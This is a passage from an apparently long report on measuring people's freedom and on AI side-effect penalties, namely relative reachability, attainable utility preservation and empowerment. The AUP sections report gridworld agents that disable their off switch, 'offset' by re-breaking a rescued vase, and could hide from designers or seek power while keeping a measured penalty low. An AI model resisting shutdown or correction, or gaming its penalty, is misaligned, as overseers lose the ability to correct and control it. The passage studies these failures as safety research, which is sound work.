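The contradiction arises because the distance to the nearest option ignores all the others. Van Hees shows that using the furthest option leads to the same contradiction. A weighted mix of nearest and furthest also fails, given five equally spaced options and a stronger axiom. Adding up the distances to every option on a menu produces a consistent ranking, but a near-duplicate can then add more to the total than a clearly different option. If a menu has holidays of one and three weeks, a two-week holiday is one week from each, so it adds two weeks of distance. A holiday one hour shorter than a week adds two weeks and two hours, since it is an hour from one and two weeks and an hour from the other. When van Hees adds an axiom to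 prevent this, he gets contradictions again.

Consistent measures of diversity do exist. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu obtained one by weakening independence further. Another, by Nehring and Puppe, gives a value to each attribute an option can have and adds up the values of the attributes on the menu, counting each once. Suppose that being a car and being a train are worth 10 each and that each colour of car is worth 1. The two cars then score 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, while the train and the red car score 10 + 10 + 1 = 21. This gives the right answer, but only because somebody chose those attributes and values. For the valley, the natural attributes would be what a livelihood provides, so the designer would again face the dispute between Sen and Nussbaum over who should draw up the list.

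### Using what people want, or might want

Sen objected to the no-choice axiom. He compared being allowed only to walk home with being allowed only to hop home on one leg, and thought it absurd to call these equally free. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already shown in 1982 that the axiom conflicts with even minimal attention to what people want. Suppose any reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Someone who can only hop gains freedom if they are also allowed to walk, but someone who can only walk gains none if they are also allowed to hop. Both end up with the same two options, so they can't have started with equal freedom.

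A planner that knew exactly what someone wanted could value a set of options by the best option in it. Economists call this value indirect utility, and it belongs to the tradition that Nussbaum rejects. Foster describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this measure, she is as free when civil engineering is the only career open to her as when she could enter any profession. An AI that had to preserve only her indirect utility could close every other profession to her, and she would lose nothing as long as it had read her wishes correctly and they never changed.

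Sen suggested a stricter test that also depends on the number of options. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if each option on the other menu can be matched with a separate option on the first that the person considers at least as good. The dam would pass this test for a person if she could match each of the four old livelihoods with a separate one that she liked at least as much. Leaving her only her favourite would fail the test. Foster reports that with five options in a strict order of preference, the test leaves about 15% of comparisons undecided.

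Both methods assume that the planner knows what the person wants. In 1979 the economist David Kreps argued that options nobody currently wants can be worth keeping, because people may be unsure what they will want later. In his model, a person commits to a menu, then discovers her preferences, and then chooses from the menu. Kenneth Arrow later turned this into a measure of freedom. It takes the value of the best option under each preference the person might have and averages these values, weighted by the probability of each preference.

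Foster illustrates Arrow's measure with the example of Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dancing and dislikes fights, and on others the reverse.

| Film | Value on a dance night | Value on a fight night |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fighting | −3 | 3 |

If each mood is equally likely, each of these films has an expected value of 0. A menu with the dance film and the fight film is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4, because she can wait to choose until she knows her mood. The dance film with the balanced film is worth 2.5, and the balanced film with the fight film is worth 1.5. This measure can rank any two menus, as Arrow insisted a measure should, but the ranking depends on how we compare the strength of her wishes in different moods. Doubling the values for fight nights doesn't change which film she prefers on any night, but it raises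 the menu with the balanced and fight films from 1.5 to 3, above the 2.5 for the dance and balanced films.

Foster's own proposal, effective freedom, doesn't need probabilities or a common scale. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might have. The drawback is that these preferences can disagree about which menu is better. Kamala would prefer a menu of the dance film and the balanced film on one night, and a menu of the balanced film and the fight film on another, so effective freedom doesn't rank the two menus.

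The result depends heavily on which preferences the planner considers possible. Suppose a young woman in the valley could herd, fish or trade. The last column below uses a count that Foster offers for settling undecided cases. A menu gets one point for each option, on the menu or not, that the menu can match or beat under every possible preference.

| Preferences she might have | Losses that reduce her effective freedom | Herding alone, or fishing and trading? | Foster's count |
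|---|---|---|---|
| Only herding > fishing > trading | Herding | Herding alone is better | 3 to 2 |
| Also fishing > herding > trading | Herding or fishing | Undecided | 2 to 2 |
| All six possible orders | Any of the three | Undecided | 1 to 2 |

If the planner is certain what she wants, it has to protect only her favourite option. If it thinks she may come to prefer fishing, it has to protect fishing too. If she might have any preference at all, one menu is sure to be at least as good as another only if it contains every option on the other. This relation, called set inclusion, allows no trade-offs between options. Foster's count then becomes the plain count of livelihoods. So counting makes sense for a planner that has no idea what anyone wants, but an AI trained on human writing has some idea.

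Some ways of combining counting with possible preferences are less successful. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, examine a rule that compares two menus by pooling their options and counting how many from each might be someone's favourite. They show that the resulting rankings can be circular. Suppose the options are a train, three buses, a bicycle and a boat, and everyone prefers the train to any of the buses, but their preferences could otherwise be anything. The three buses beat the bicycle and the boat by 3 to 2, the bicycle and the boat beat the train by 2 to 1, and the train beats the three buses by 1 to 0. Under this rule, a planner could replace the buses with the train, the train with the bicycle and the boat, and those with the original buses, and report an improvement at every step.

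Effective freedom assumes that people learn what they want before they choose. In that case the balanced film adds nothing to a menu that already has the other two, because Kamala would never pick it. Sen also considered what happens if she has to choose before she knows her mood. The balanced film is then the safe choice, since its worst value is 0 while the others could turn out to be worth −5 or −3. People often have to commit early, for instance when they train for an occupation. A planner that protected only the options that might turn out to be someone's favourite could take away the modest, reliable occupation that a cautious person would have chosen.

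### Whose preferences count as possible

Adaptive preferences also make it hard to decide which preferences to include, since the obvious candidates are the person's own, and these can change to fit the options available. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If the planner goes by his new preference, the ban counts as no loss to him.

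*On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) avoids this by using the preferences that a reasonable person might have in someone's position. A reasonable person could want to be a doctor, so the ban reduces Bob's freedom whatever he now thinks. But it is hard to define a reasonable preference in a way that most people would accept. The philosopher Constanze Binder proposed deriving reasonable preferences from each person's deeper values. Costella replies that people may not know how to rank the options by their values, and that others would struggle to learn those values. She argues instead that a person's actual preferences are enough if we use them to judge whether an option helps the person express who they are.

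Van Hees and Wissenburg (1999), in *Freedom and Opportunity*, find serious problems with all three approaches, based on a person's fixed preferences, possible future preferences or the preferences of reasonable people. They conclude that the resulting measures differ in their moral standards for what makes an option good, rather than in what they mean by freedom. For an AI, this means that choosing which possible preferences to include is a moral decision, even if it looks like a technical setting. If a designer leaves herding off the list of things a reasonable person might want, the AI will give no weight to keeping the pasture usable for herding.

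### One option or a thousand

All these methods start from a list of options that somebody has drawn up. The nine new livelihoods in the valley might be nine different trades, or nine job titles at one power station. If a planner's penalty depended on the count, it could lower the penalty by grouping the old jobs into broad categories and splitting the new ones into narrow ones, for example by listing every shift separately so that nine jobs became ninety.

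Counting options requires deciding what counts as one option, which is known as the individuation problem. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, compares a fridge with fifty identical cans of Coke to one with five hundred. Each can is strictly a separate option, if only because it sits in a different place, but the extra 450 hardly matter. He also imagines a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but issues the licences in many fonts and layouts, which gives its citizens many options but very little variety.

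The obvious remedy is to merge similar options, but which options are similar depends on how they are described. The philosopher Lawrence Crocker observed that someone who could be a baseball pitcher or a poet is freer than someone who could be a pitcher or a shortstop. Most people would agree, because they sort jobs by what the work is like. Garnett points out that if they sorted jobs by first letter, pitchers and poets would be grouped together and shortstops would be separate. He concludes that people's judgements of variety reflect their practical interests, since nobody has any use for sorting jobs by first letter.

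The political philosopher Ian Carter nevertheless defends measuring freedom without weighting options by their value. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021), he argued that freedom is valuable as such, and not only because of the particular things it allows people to do. If a measure weights every option by its value, it measures the value of the options, and the concept of freedom adds nothing. Garnett gives several reasons for caring about freedom in this general way, including that any judgement about which options are valuable may be wrong, and that everyone can learn from people who try ways of living that others disapprove of. Both reasons apply with some force to an AI that affects millions of people, since one mistaken judgement could close the same option to all of them.

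Carter measures the extent of the physical changes a person could make, rather than simply counting options, and considers actions in the combinations the person could perform. This is still a measure of options, because it concerns changes the person could make, not ones that have happened. It would treat the locked door from the first section as a serious loss, since the woman could otherwise have walked anywhere in town. It might treat the changed password as a much smaller loss, because paying the rent involves very little physical change.

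Carter hoped that a physical measure would also avoid overcounting near-duplicates. With one brand of washing powder, a person can already wash their clothes, so a second brand adds little more than the ability to take a different box off the shelf. Twenty-one brands therefore needn't give three times as much freedom as seven. According to Garnett, the philosopher Matthew Kramer objected, pointing out that Carter's formula counts washing the clothes again with every brand. Carter accepted that the formula was probably at fault. Garnett adds a case that a better formula might not solve. One restaurant offers fifty different wines and another offers fifty merlots. Drinking from either list has almost the same physical effects, but the first list is much more varied.

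In *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, Sugden (2003) concludes that nobody can measure opportunity in the sense that matters most. Any measure has to divide options into categories. Unless the categories are arbitrary, they reflect what people normally want, so the measure is biased against anyone who wants something original. Sugden asks why a measure should describe change as a physicist would rather than as a biologist or an artist.

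Carter answers that a definition of freedom can leave out all ethical terms even if people have ethical reasons for adopting it. Garnett largely agrees, because the reasons for valuing opportunity can help to decide which measure is best. He recommends combining the value of particular options, their variety and their number. He includes number as a safeguard in case the judgements of value and variety are mistaken. This is a reasonable defence of measuring something, but it doesn't remove Sugden's worry about bias, because a planner with a list of existing occupations wouldn't notice that it had ruled out one that nobody has thought of yet.

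### What an option constraint inherits

To rank every pair of menus non-arbitrarily, a designer has to choose how to describe the options, how to measure the distances between them, or which goals people might have. Set inclusion needs neither distances nor goals, but it can't rank the valley before and after the dam, and it still depends on how the options are described. If the new lake has carp, a planner who lists "fishing" may find that option intact, while one who lists "catching river trout" finds it gone.

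A designer could accept an incomplete ranking and forbid the planner to act unless nobody would be worse off under any possible preference. London and Heidari's second condition amounts to a test of this kind, where the possible preferences are all the ways of balancing a person's own goals against each other. With a wider range of preferences, somebody could object more often, so the planner could carry out fewer projects.

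An objective of the form r − β·d, reward minus a weighted penalty, needs a number for d in every case, so it can't leave any case undecided. Attainable utility preservation gets that number by measuring how well an agent could do at a set of auxiliary goals, which may be drawn at random, while information-theoretic empowerment measures options in bits. Drawing goals at random doesn't make the measure neutral, because someone still has to choose the possible goals and how likely each one is. If a thousand of them concern electricity and only one concerns pasture, a dam that generates power but floods pasture will look like a clear gain.

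## Attainable utility preservation

What people can do is hard to quantify. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) avoids this difficulty by measuring what the AI itself can do. Turner and several co-authors developed it as a general remedy for side effects, building on an earlier measure called relative reachability.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues started from an older safety rule, which requires an agent to remain able to return to a baseline state. They define the reachability of a state as γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there by the best route. If chance affects N, they take the average of γ^N. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. The older rule sets the penalty at 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. Any irreversible act therefore receives the full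 penalty of 1, and an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

Relative reachability takes every state into account:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, and gains for some states do not offset losses for others.

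Krakovna and colleagues compared the two rules in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box down is quicker but wedges it permanently in a corner. If the agent pushes the box right, it can push it back later, but this leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so neither route allows a return to the exact starting state. The older rule therefore gives both routes a penalty of 1, and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more, because every state with the box anywhere else becomes unreachable, and the agent took the longer route.

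The formula gives every state the same weight. Suppose the planner's model of the valley distinguishes 1,000 arrangements of a gravel heap, and also whether the road to the clinic is open or closed, and that the planner can reach all 2,000 resulting states, however long it takes. If it closes the road for good, it loses 1,000 states and d = 0.5. If it sets the gravel in concrete, it loses 1,998 states and d = 0.999. Fixing the gravel therefore counts for about twice as much as closing the road, because the model describes the gravel in more detail. Economists who count the options on a menu have the same problem with near-duplicates.

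Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. This would fix the example, but somebody would then have to judge which states matter. The exact measure also takes a lot of computation because it needs the reachability of every state from every other, which means 4 million pairs even for the valley's 2,000 states.

### The attainable utility penalty

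*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures the agent's ability to pursue goals instead of its ability to reach states. It assumes that designers will often specify a task wrongly and correct it later. Designers can redirect a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but new instructions won't help if the robot has already wrecked the machine it needs. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the corrected goal, even though nobody can yet say what that goal is.

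The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't pursuing, and the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the Q-value of action a in state s, for each goal i. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the method uses three formulas:

- PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|
- SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)
- AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the actual task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by SCALE makes the units irrelevant, since doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both sums.

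For example, suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 8 if it does nothing. Taking a short cut would knock over a vase, leaving the first goal at 10 and reducing the second to 2. The penalty is |10 − 10| + |2 − 8| = 6 and the scale is 10 + 8 = 18. With λ = 0.67, the robot loses 0.67 × 6/18, or about 0.22. If finishing the task earns a reward of 1, the short cut is worth about 0.78. A detour takes four more steps and disturbs nothing. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, it is worth 0.996⁴, or about 0.984, so the robot takes the detour. With λ = 0.04, the robot would lose only 0.013 by taking the short cut, which would then be worth about 0.987, so it would break the vase.

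In the experiments, the program created each auxiliary goal by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals weren't about vases or anything else in particular. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Turner explained that such goals could still protect things people care about because abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, an agent that dies can't pursue any goal, and an agent that becomes faster can pursue most goals better. He added that he had no formal account of this pattern when he wrote the first paper.

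Random goals don't solve the problem of equal weights, and they can make it worse. Suppose the planner in the valley is patient and can stay in whichever state it likes best. If it can reach n states and each has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average. With all 2,000 states reachable, that average is 0.9995. Closing the clinic road lowers it only to 0.9990, because one of the remaining 1,000 states is almost certain to be nearly as good. Concreting the gravel leaves two states and lowers it to 0.67, a loss more than 600 times as large.

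Filan raised a similar worry on AXRP about a world full of gas, where people might care about the temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule. Turner answered that auxiliary goals should have the same form as the task's reward, which would normally refer to objects. In most towns, this would exclude gravel from the calculation, but only because someone has decided what goals can refer to.

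### Three baselines and a rescued vase

The penalty can compare acting with doing nothing in several ways. Turner and his co-authors illustrate them with a robot that earns a reward for rescuing things thrown away by mistake. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end unless the robot lifts it off.

The first possible baseline is the starting state, in which the vase is whole. This discourages the robot from breaking the vase, but it also penalizes the robot for every change in the world, including the movement of a clock's hands. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi test, agents with this baseline took the dish away from the hungry customer, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility.

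The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never acted. The vase is broken in that world, so the robot is penalized at every step for as long as the vase survives. If the penalty is 0.05 per step and fifteen steps remain, the penalties for saving the vase total 0.75. The robot scores higher if it lifts the vase off the belt, collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed. Researchers call this offsetting. Filan gave an example in which an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

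Turner and colleagues chose a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot receives one penalty for lifting the vase off. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the robot is penalized for putting it back but not for leaving it alone.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The usual remedy is to simulate further ahead, so that the agent compares what happens if it acts now and does nothing for a while afterward with what happens if it does nothing throughout.

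Even so, some cases remain difficult. On AXRP, Filan described a robot that has to open a door to leave a house, after which the wind will blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the robot is penalized for closing the door and saving the vase. Turner said that simulating ahead might not help, since a robot that always meant to shut the door behind it could be penalized once for opening it and again for closing it. Filan suggested treating the wind differently from people's reactions, or letting the robot undo the effects of steps toward its task but not the effects of the task itself. Turner thought both ideas would probably get messy and leave edge cases to exploit.

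Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the agent stops steering. If that crash is the baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. They suggest "keep following the road" as a better baseline, but find it hard to define such a default without knowing the task.

### Why gains in ability also count

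The vertical bars in the penalty take the absolute value of each change, so gains in ability are penalized as much as losses. If the robot's shortcut had raised the second goal from 8 to 14, the penalty would have been the same 0.22. This looks perverse, since nobody minds if the robot gets better at the right goal.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. Suppose the designers are about to shut the robot down to correct it. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so its Q-values will fall to zero. If it disables the switch, they stay high. A rule against losses alone would let it disable the switch without penalty, because its abilities would be greater than if it had done nothing. Counting gains makes disabling the switch one of the most heavily penalized things it can do.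 When Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, as expected, while agents penalized for any change left it alone.

They add that the second kind of penalty also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want, which matters for projects as large as the dam. This penalty also means that AUP isn't quite an option constraint, because it limits how far the AI's abilities may rise as well as how far they may fall. The formula makes sense only because it measures the AI's own options. If it were applied directly to people's options, it would penalize an AI for teaching someone to read.

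### The gridworld experiments

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. Levels lasted at most 20 steps. By default the agent had 30 random auxiliary goals, with λ = 0.67. It earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers deducted 2 points from its score, but the agent did not see this deduction.

| World | What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, learning by trial and error | AUP, planning ahead |
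|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling its off switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase and then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

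The trial-and-error version failed in Correction because shutdown was a delayed effect. The agent had two steps to disable the switch. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent pursues the auxiliary goal from then on, and it could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actually being shut down would have made it 250. The planning version had a perfect model of the world and simulated doing nothing up to the ninth step, by which time an idle agent would be off.

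Turner and his co-authors then changed one design choice at a time in the planning version. The agent failed Interference and Correction when its baseline was the starting state, Offset when its baseline was inaction, and Correction when it was penalized only for losses. These results support using stepwise inaction as the baseline and penalizing gains as well as losses. They give less support to using goals instead of states, and the researchers predict that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used that baseline and also counted gains.

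The agent also needed only five auxiliary goals instead of the default 30. If the ability to reach one goal had little to do with the ability to reach another, the researchers would have expected to draw an enormous number before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". The result is perhaps less surprising in such a small world, because a random goal puts a value on every state, including every position of the crate, so nearly any goal gives the agent something to lose by wedging it.

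A detail of the set-up also affected the test results. Reaching the goal square ended the level, and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled SCALE, and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default setting. With λ above 1, the agent never finished.

### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. SafeLife has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, and a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Its reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns, and the researchers measured side effects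 by how far these ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, because random rewards for every state would have been impossible to learn here. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this reward, and then 3.9 million steps on the real task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers compared this agent with one trained without any penalty by PPO, a standard learning algorithm. They also tried a simple state constraint, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the start.

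| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to PPO | Reward with AUP | Results of the state constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO | Usually no reward at all |
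| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar to PPO | Far fewer side effects, less reward than AUP |

The last column lets us compare protecting states with protecting options. In the three worlds where little changed by itself, the state constraint was at least competitive, and in two of them it protected the green cells better. The scoring favored it, because the researchers measured side effects as changes in the state of those cells. But the constraint also made the agent avoid harmless changes, such as moving a crate that it could easily have put back. In the world that kept changing by itself, which is much more like a real town, the constrained agent wandered about and got almost nothing done.

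AUP worked well with one goal but worse with four or eight, even though more goals had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues said they were surprised by this and could not explain it. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising λ further made it stop moving. The researchers tested the agents mostly on the few levels used for training. Side effects generally increased when the agents trained on more levels, though even the worst AUP setting did better than PPO.

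These experiments are now six or seven years old, and recent work has borrowed the form of the penalty more than the idea behind it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three weaknesses of the original method. It needs an optimal Q-value for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and guarantees nothing about how often the agent will do harm. They replace the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalize an action by how far its scores differ from those of a safe default. They also adjust λ continually. If the target is one bad outcome in twenty, λ rises by 0.95 units after each bad outcome and falls by 0.05 after each acceptable one. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of bad outcomes came close to the target. But an overseer's opinion on whether code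 follows the usual conventions doesn't measure what anyone can do, so these results don't show whether preserving options works.

### The AI's options and people's options

All of these tests measure the agent's own ability to reach goals, although the method is ultimately meant to protect people's options. Turner defends this substitution by arguing that the AI stays able to do the right thing and people stay able to correct it.

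Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned this into a theorem. Their AI doesn't know its true goal at first, and at every step there is a probability p that a person will reveal it. They compare it to a driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere convenient for many possible customers. Until the AI learns its goal, its best policy is to maximise

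R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

where E averages over all the goals it might turn out to have, R(s) is the immediate reward under one of these goals, and V_R(s) is the most it could earn from state s onwards if that goal were the true one. With rewards between 0 and 1, p = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the first term is at most 0.95. The second can reach 0.05 × 100 = 5, so staying able to serve many goals can easily outweigh immediate reward.

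This is a good argument for an AI that keeps its options open, but it doesn't justify AUP, because the AI in the theorem does better by gaining ability, which AUP penalizes. The theorem also assumes that the AI's actions don't affect when the person reveals the goal. An AI that hides from its designers violates this assumption, and Turner and colleagues warn that an AI sharing the world with people might prevent them from correcting it, or go so far away that they can't easily reach it.

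The model also assumes that the person can announce a goal but can't otherwise affect the world, which matters more for the question of whose options count. It can therefore represent a person losing the ability to leave a room only as the AI losing the ability to let them out. The same paper also tests the agent in two of the gridworlds by giving it, at the tenth step, a goal it has never seen. This is a sensible test of whether a correction would work, but it still scores only what the agent could do next.

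A robot can take away a person's options while barely changing its own. Suppose it locks a woman in a room and keeps the key. The SafeLife paper shows that if the robot can get from either state to the other within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then its attainable utility for any goal differs between them by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.996 and k = 3, this limit is about 3, while attainable utility can be as high as 250. The penalty for locking her in is therefore small, because the robot can easily unlock the door, even though she can't.

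Changing the password to her bank account works the same way if the robot knows the new one. In the valley, the planner could take over the herd and look after it with machines. It could still pursue any goal involving cattle as well as before, but the herders would have no animals.

The substitution can also make a helpful act look harmful. A robot that gives the woman its only key can no longer open the door at will, so AUP penalizes it, even though she can now come and go freely. Turner gave a milder example on AXRP, saying that a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person, so its Q-value would not always measure the person's.

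Some damage does reduce both the AI's options and people's, such as breaking a vase, wrecking a machine or permanently flooding a pasture. The AI's options work best as a stand-in for people's when the damage is physical, permanent and to things that anyone might use, which is also what most of the gridworlds tested. They work worst when one party controls what the other needs, as a powerful AI easily could. Balogh proves more generally that if neither an agent's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the people it affects, changing which outcomes count as harmful doesn't change what it learns. AUP avoids this problem only to the extent that harm to people also changes what the AI can do.

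An alternative is to measure people's attainable utility directly. The SafeLife paper mentions earlier work by others on an agent that preserves the prospects of another agent in the same world. An AI would need a model of people's possible actions to do this for them, and that difficulty was a large part of why Turner measured the robot's abilities instead.

### Turner's later assessment

By 2021, Turner had largely lost hope of using AUP to make very capable AI safe, though he still saw a use for it in stopping robots from breaking things. One reason was that lowering λ allows an AI more impact, so competing companies each have a reason to set it a little lower than their rivals, and one of them will probably go too far.

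Turner also thought that the worst losses would come from an AI taking power from people, rather than from broken vases. He doubted that there was a clean way to prevent this in an AI that still maximised some objective. A capable agent might keep its measured penalty low while defeating the purpose of the measure. He expected AUP to make an agent more willing to be switched off in some settings, but to do little about manipulation, except where the agent manipulates people to gain power. He would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent correctable. This undermines the case for using the AI's options in place of people's, because that case depends on people being able to correct the AI.

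In his 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner states that he offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. That year, he and his co-authors also added a footnote to their paper on the theorem, warning that treating a reward function as the goal an agent will pursue can be misleading. Turner had come to see reward mainly as something that reinforces whatever computations led to it during training. On that view, an agent trained with the AUP penalty may learn habits that kept the penalty low in training without aiming to preserve anyone's options, including its own.

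## Information-theoretic empowerment

Information-theoretic empowerment is the most information, in bits, that someone's actions can carry into future states of the world. A person has high empowerment if they can reliably bring about whichever of many different results they choose, and none if the same thing happens whatever they do. Unlike attainable utility preservation, which measures how well the AI could pursue a list of goals, researchers can calculate empowerment without specifying any goals, and for a person as well as a machine.

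### Bits, noise and channel capacity

Empowerment comes from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. In that theory, a sender puts signals into a channel, such as a telephone line, and a receiver tries to tell from the output what the sender put in. Empowerment treats the world as the channel, a person's actions as the signals, and the state that follows as the output.

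Entropy measures uncertainty about something in bits. If a result s has probability p(s), the entropy is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely results have 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. The mutual information between actions and results is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the action is known. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that it combines two things: how varied the results are, and how far the actions control them.

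Mutual information also depends on how often the person takes each action. Someone who always does the same thing transmits no information, however many alternatives they have. Channel capacity doesn't depend on how often they take each action, because it is the largest mutual information that any mix of actions could produce.

Suppose a woman can walk north, south, east or west, and each road leads to a different place. Her choice of road gives the most information about where she ends up if she takes each road a quarter of the time. Her destination is then uncertain by 2 bits, and knowing her direction removes all of that uncertainty, so the capacity is 2 bits.

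If the north and east roads both lead to the market, the four roads lead to only three places. Taking each road a quarter of the time would get her to the market half the time, which gives 1.5 bits. The best mix takes her to each place a third of the time, so the capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Unreliable results also lower capacity. Suppose a lift has an "up" button and a "down" button but goes the wrong way 10% of the time. If a passenger presses each button half the time, the uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. Knowing which button was pressed reduces that uncertainty to −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits, just over half that of a reliable lift. A lift that goes the wrong way half the time has no capacity, but one that always goes the wrong way has a full bit, because anyone who knows about the fault can press the other button.

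### The original definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, develop a measure that they had introduced in 2005. An agent's n-step empowerment is

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ₊₁)

where A₁ to Aₙ are its next n actions, Sₙ₊₁ is what its sensors register afterwards, and the maximum is over every way of mixing action sequences. In this version the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and can't react to what happens on the way. The formula describes what the agent could do, so its actual habits don't matter.

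The three researchers were looking for a drive that evolution might have given to many kinds of organism. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person, so a general tendency to seek options might help all of them survive.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that when the result of every action is certain, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In a maze of 100 squares, an agent that could move or stay put at each of five steps could reach 11 squares from the worst starting position and 46 from the best, so its empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits.

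Without noise, empowerment is Pattanaik and Xu's count of options on a logarithmic scale. The valley's four livelihoods come to 2 bits and the eleven after the dam to 3.46, so the dam still looks like a gain. Empowerment improves on the simple count by merging actions with the same result and giving less weight to unreliable ones. But the logarithm also means that every halving of the options lowers empowerment by 1 bit, whether from 1,000 to 500 or from two to one, even though only the second loss leaves a person with no choice.

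When outcomes are noisy, researchers usually compute the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all action sequences equally likely, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the sequences whose results differ most from the average result. The algorithm quickly becomes impractical as sequences get longer, because an agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and almost ten million over ten. Most work on assisting people therefore uses a measure that takes less computation than capacity.

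### From the robot's empowerment to a person's

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed using the measure in place of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Robots of the time could not reliably interpret a word like "harm", and people argue about its meaning too. Salge and Polani replaced each law with a quantity for the robot to increase:

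- for protecting people, the person's own empowerment;
- for obedience, the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, which is high when the robot stays within reach and responds consistently;
- for self-preservation, the robot's own empowerment, which falls to zero if the robot breaks.

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, but standing there only makes a difference when the person is close enough to walk through. The robot lowers the person's empowerment when it stands right next to them, because it gets in their way.

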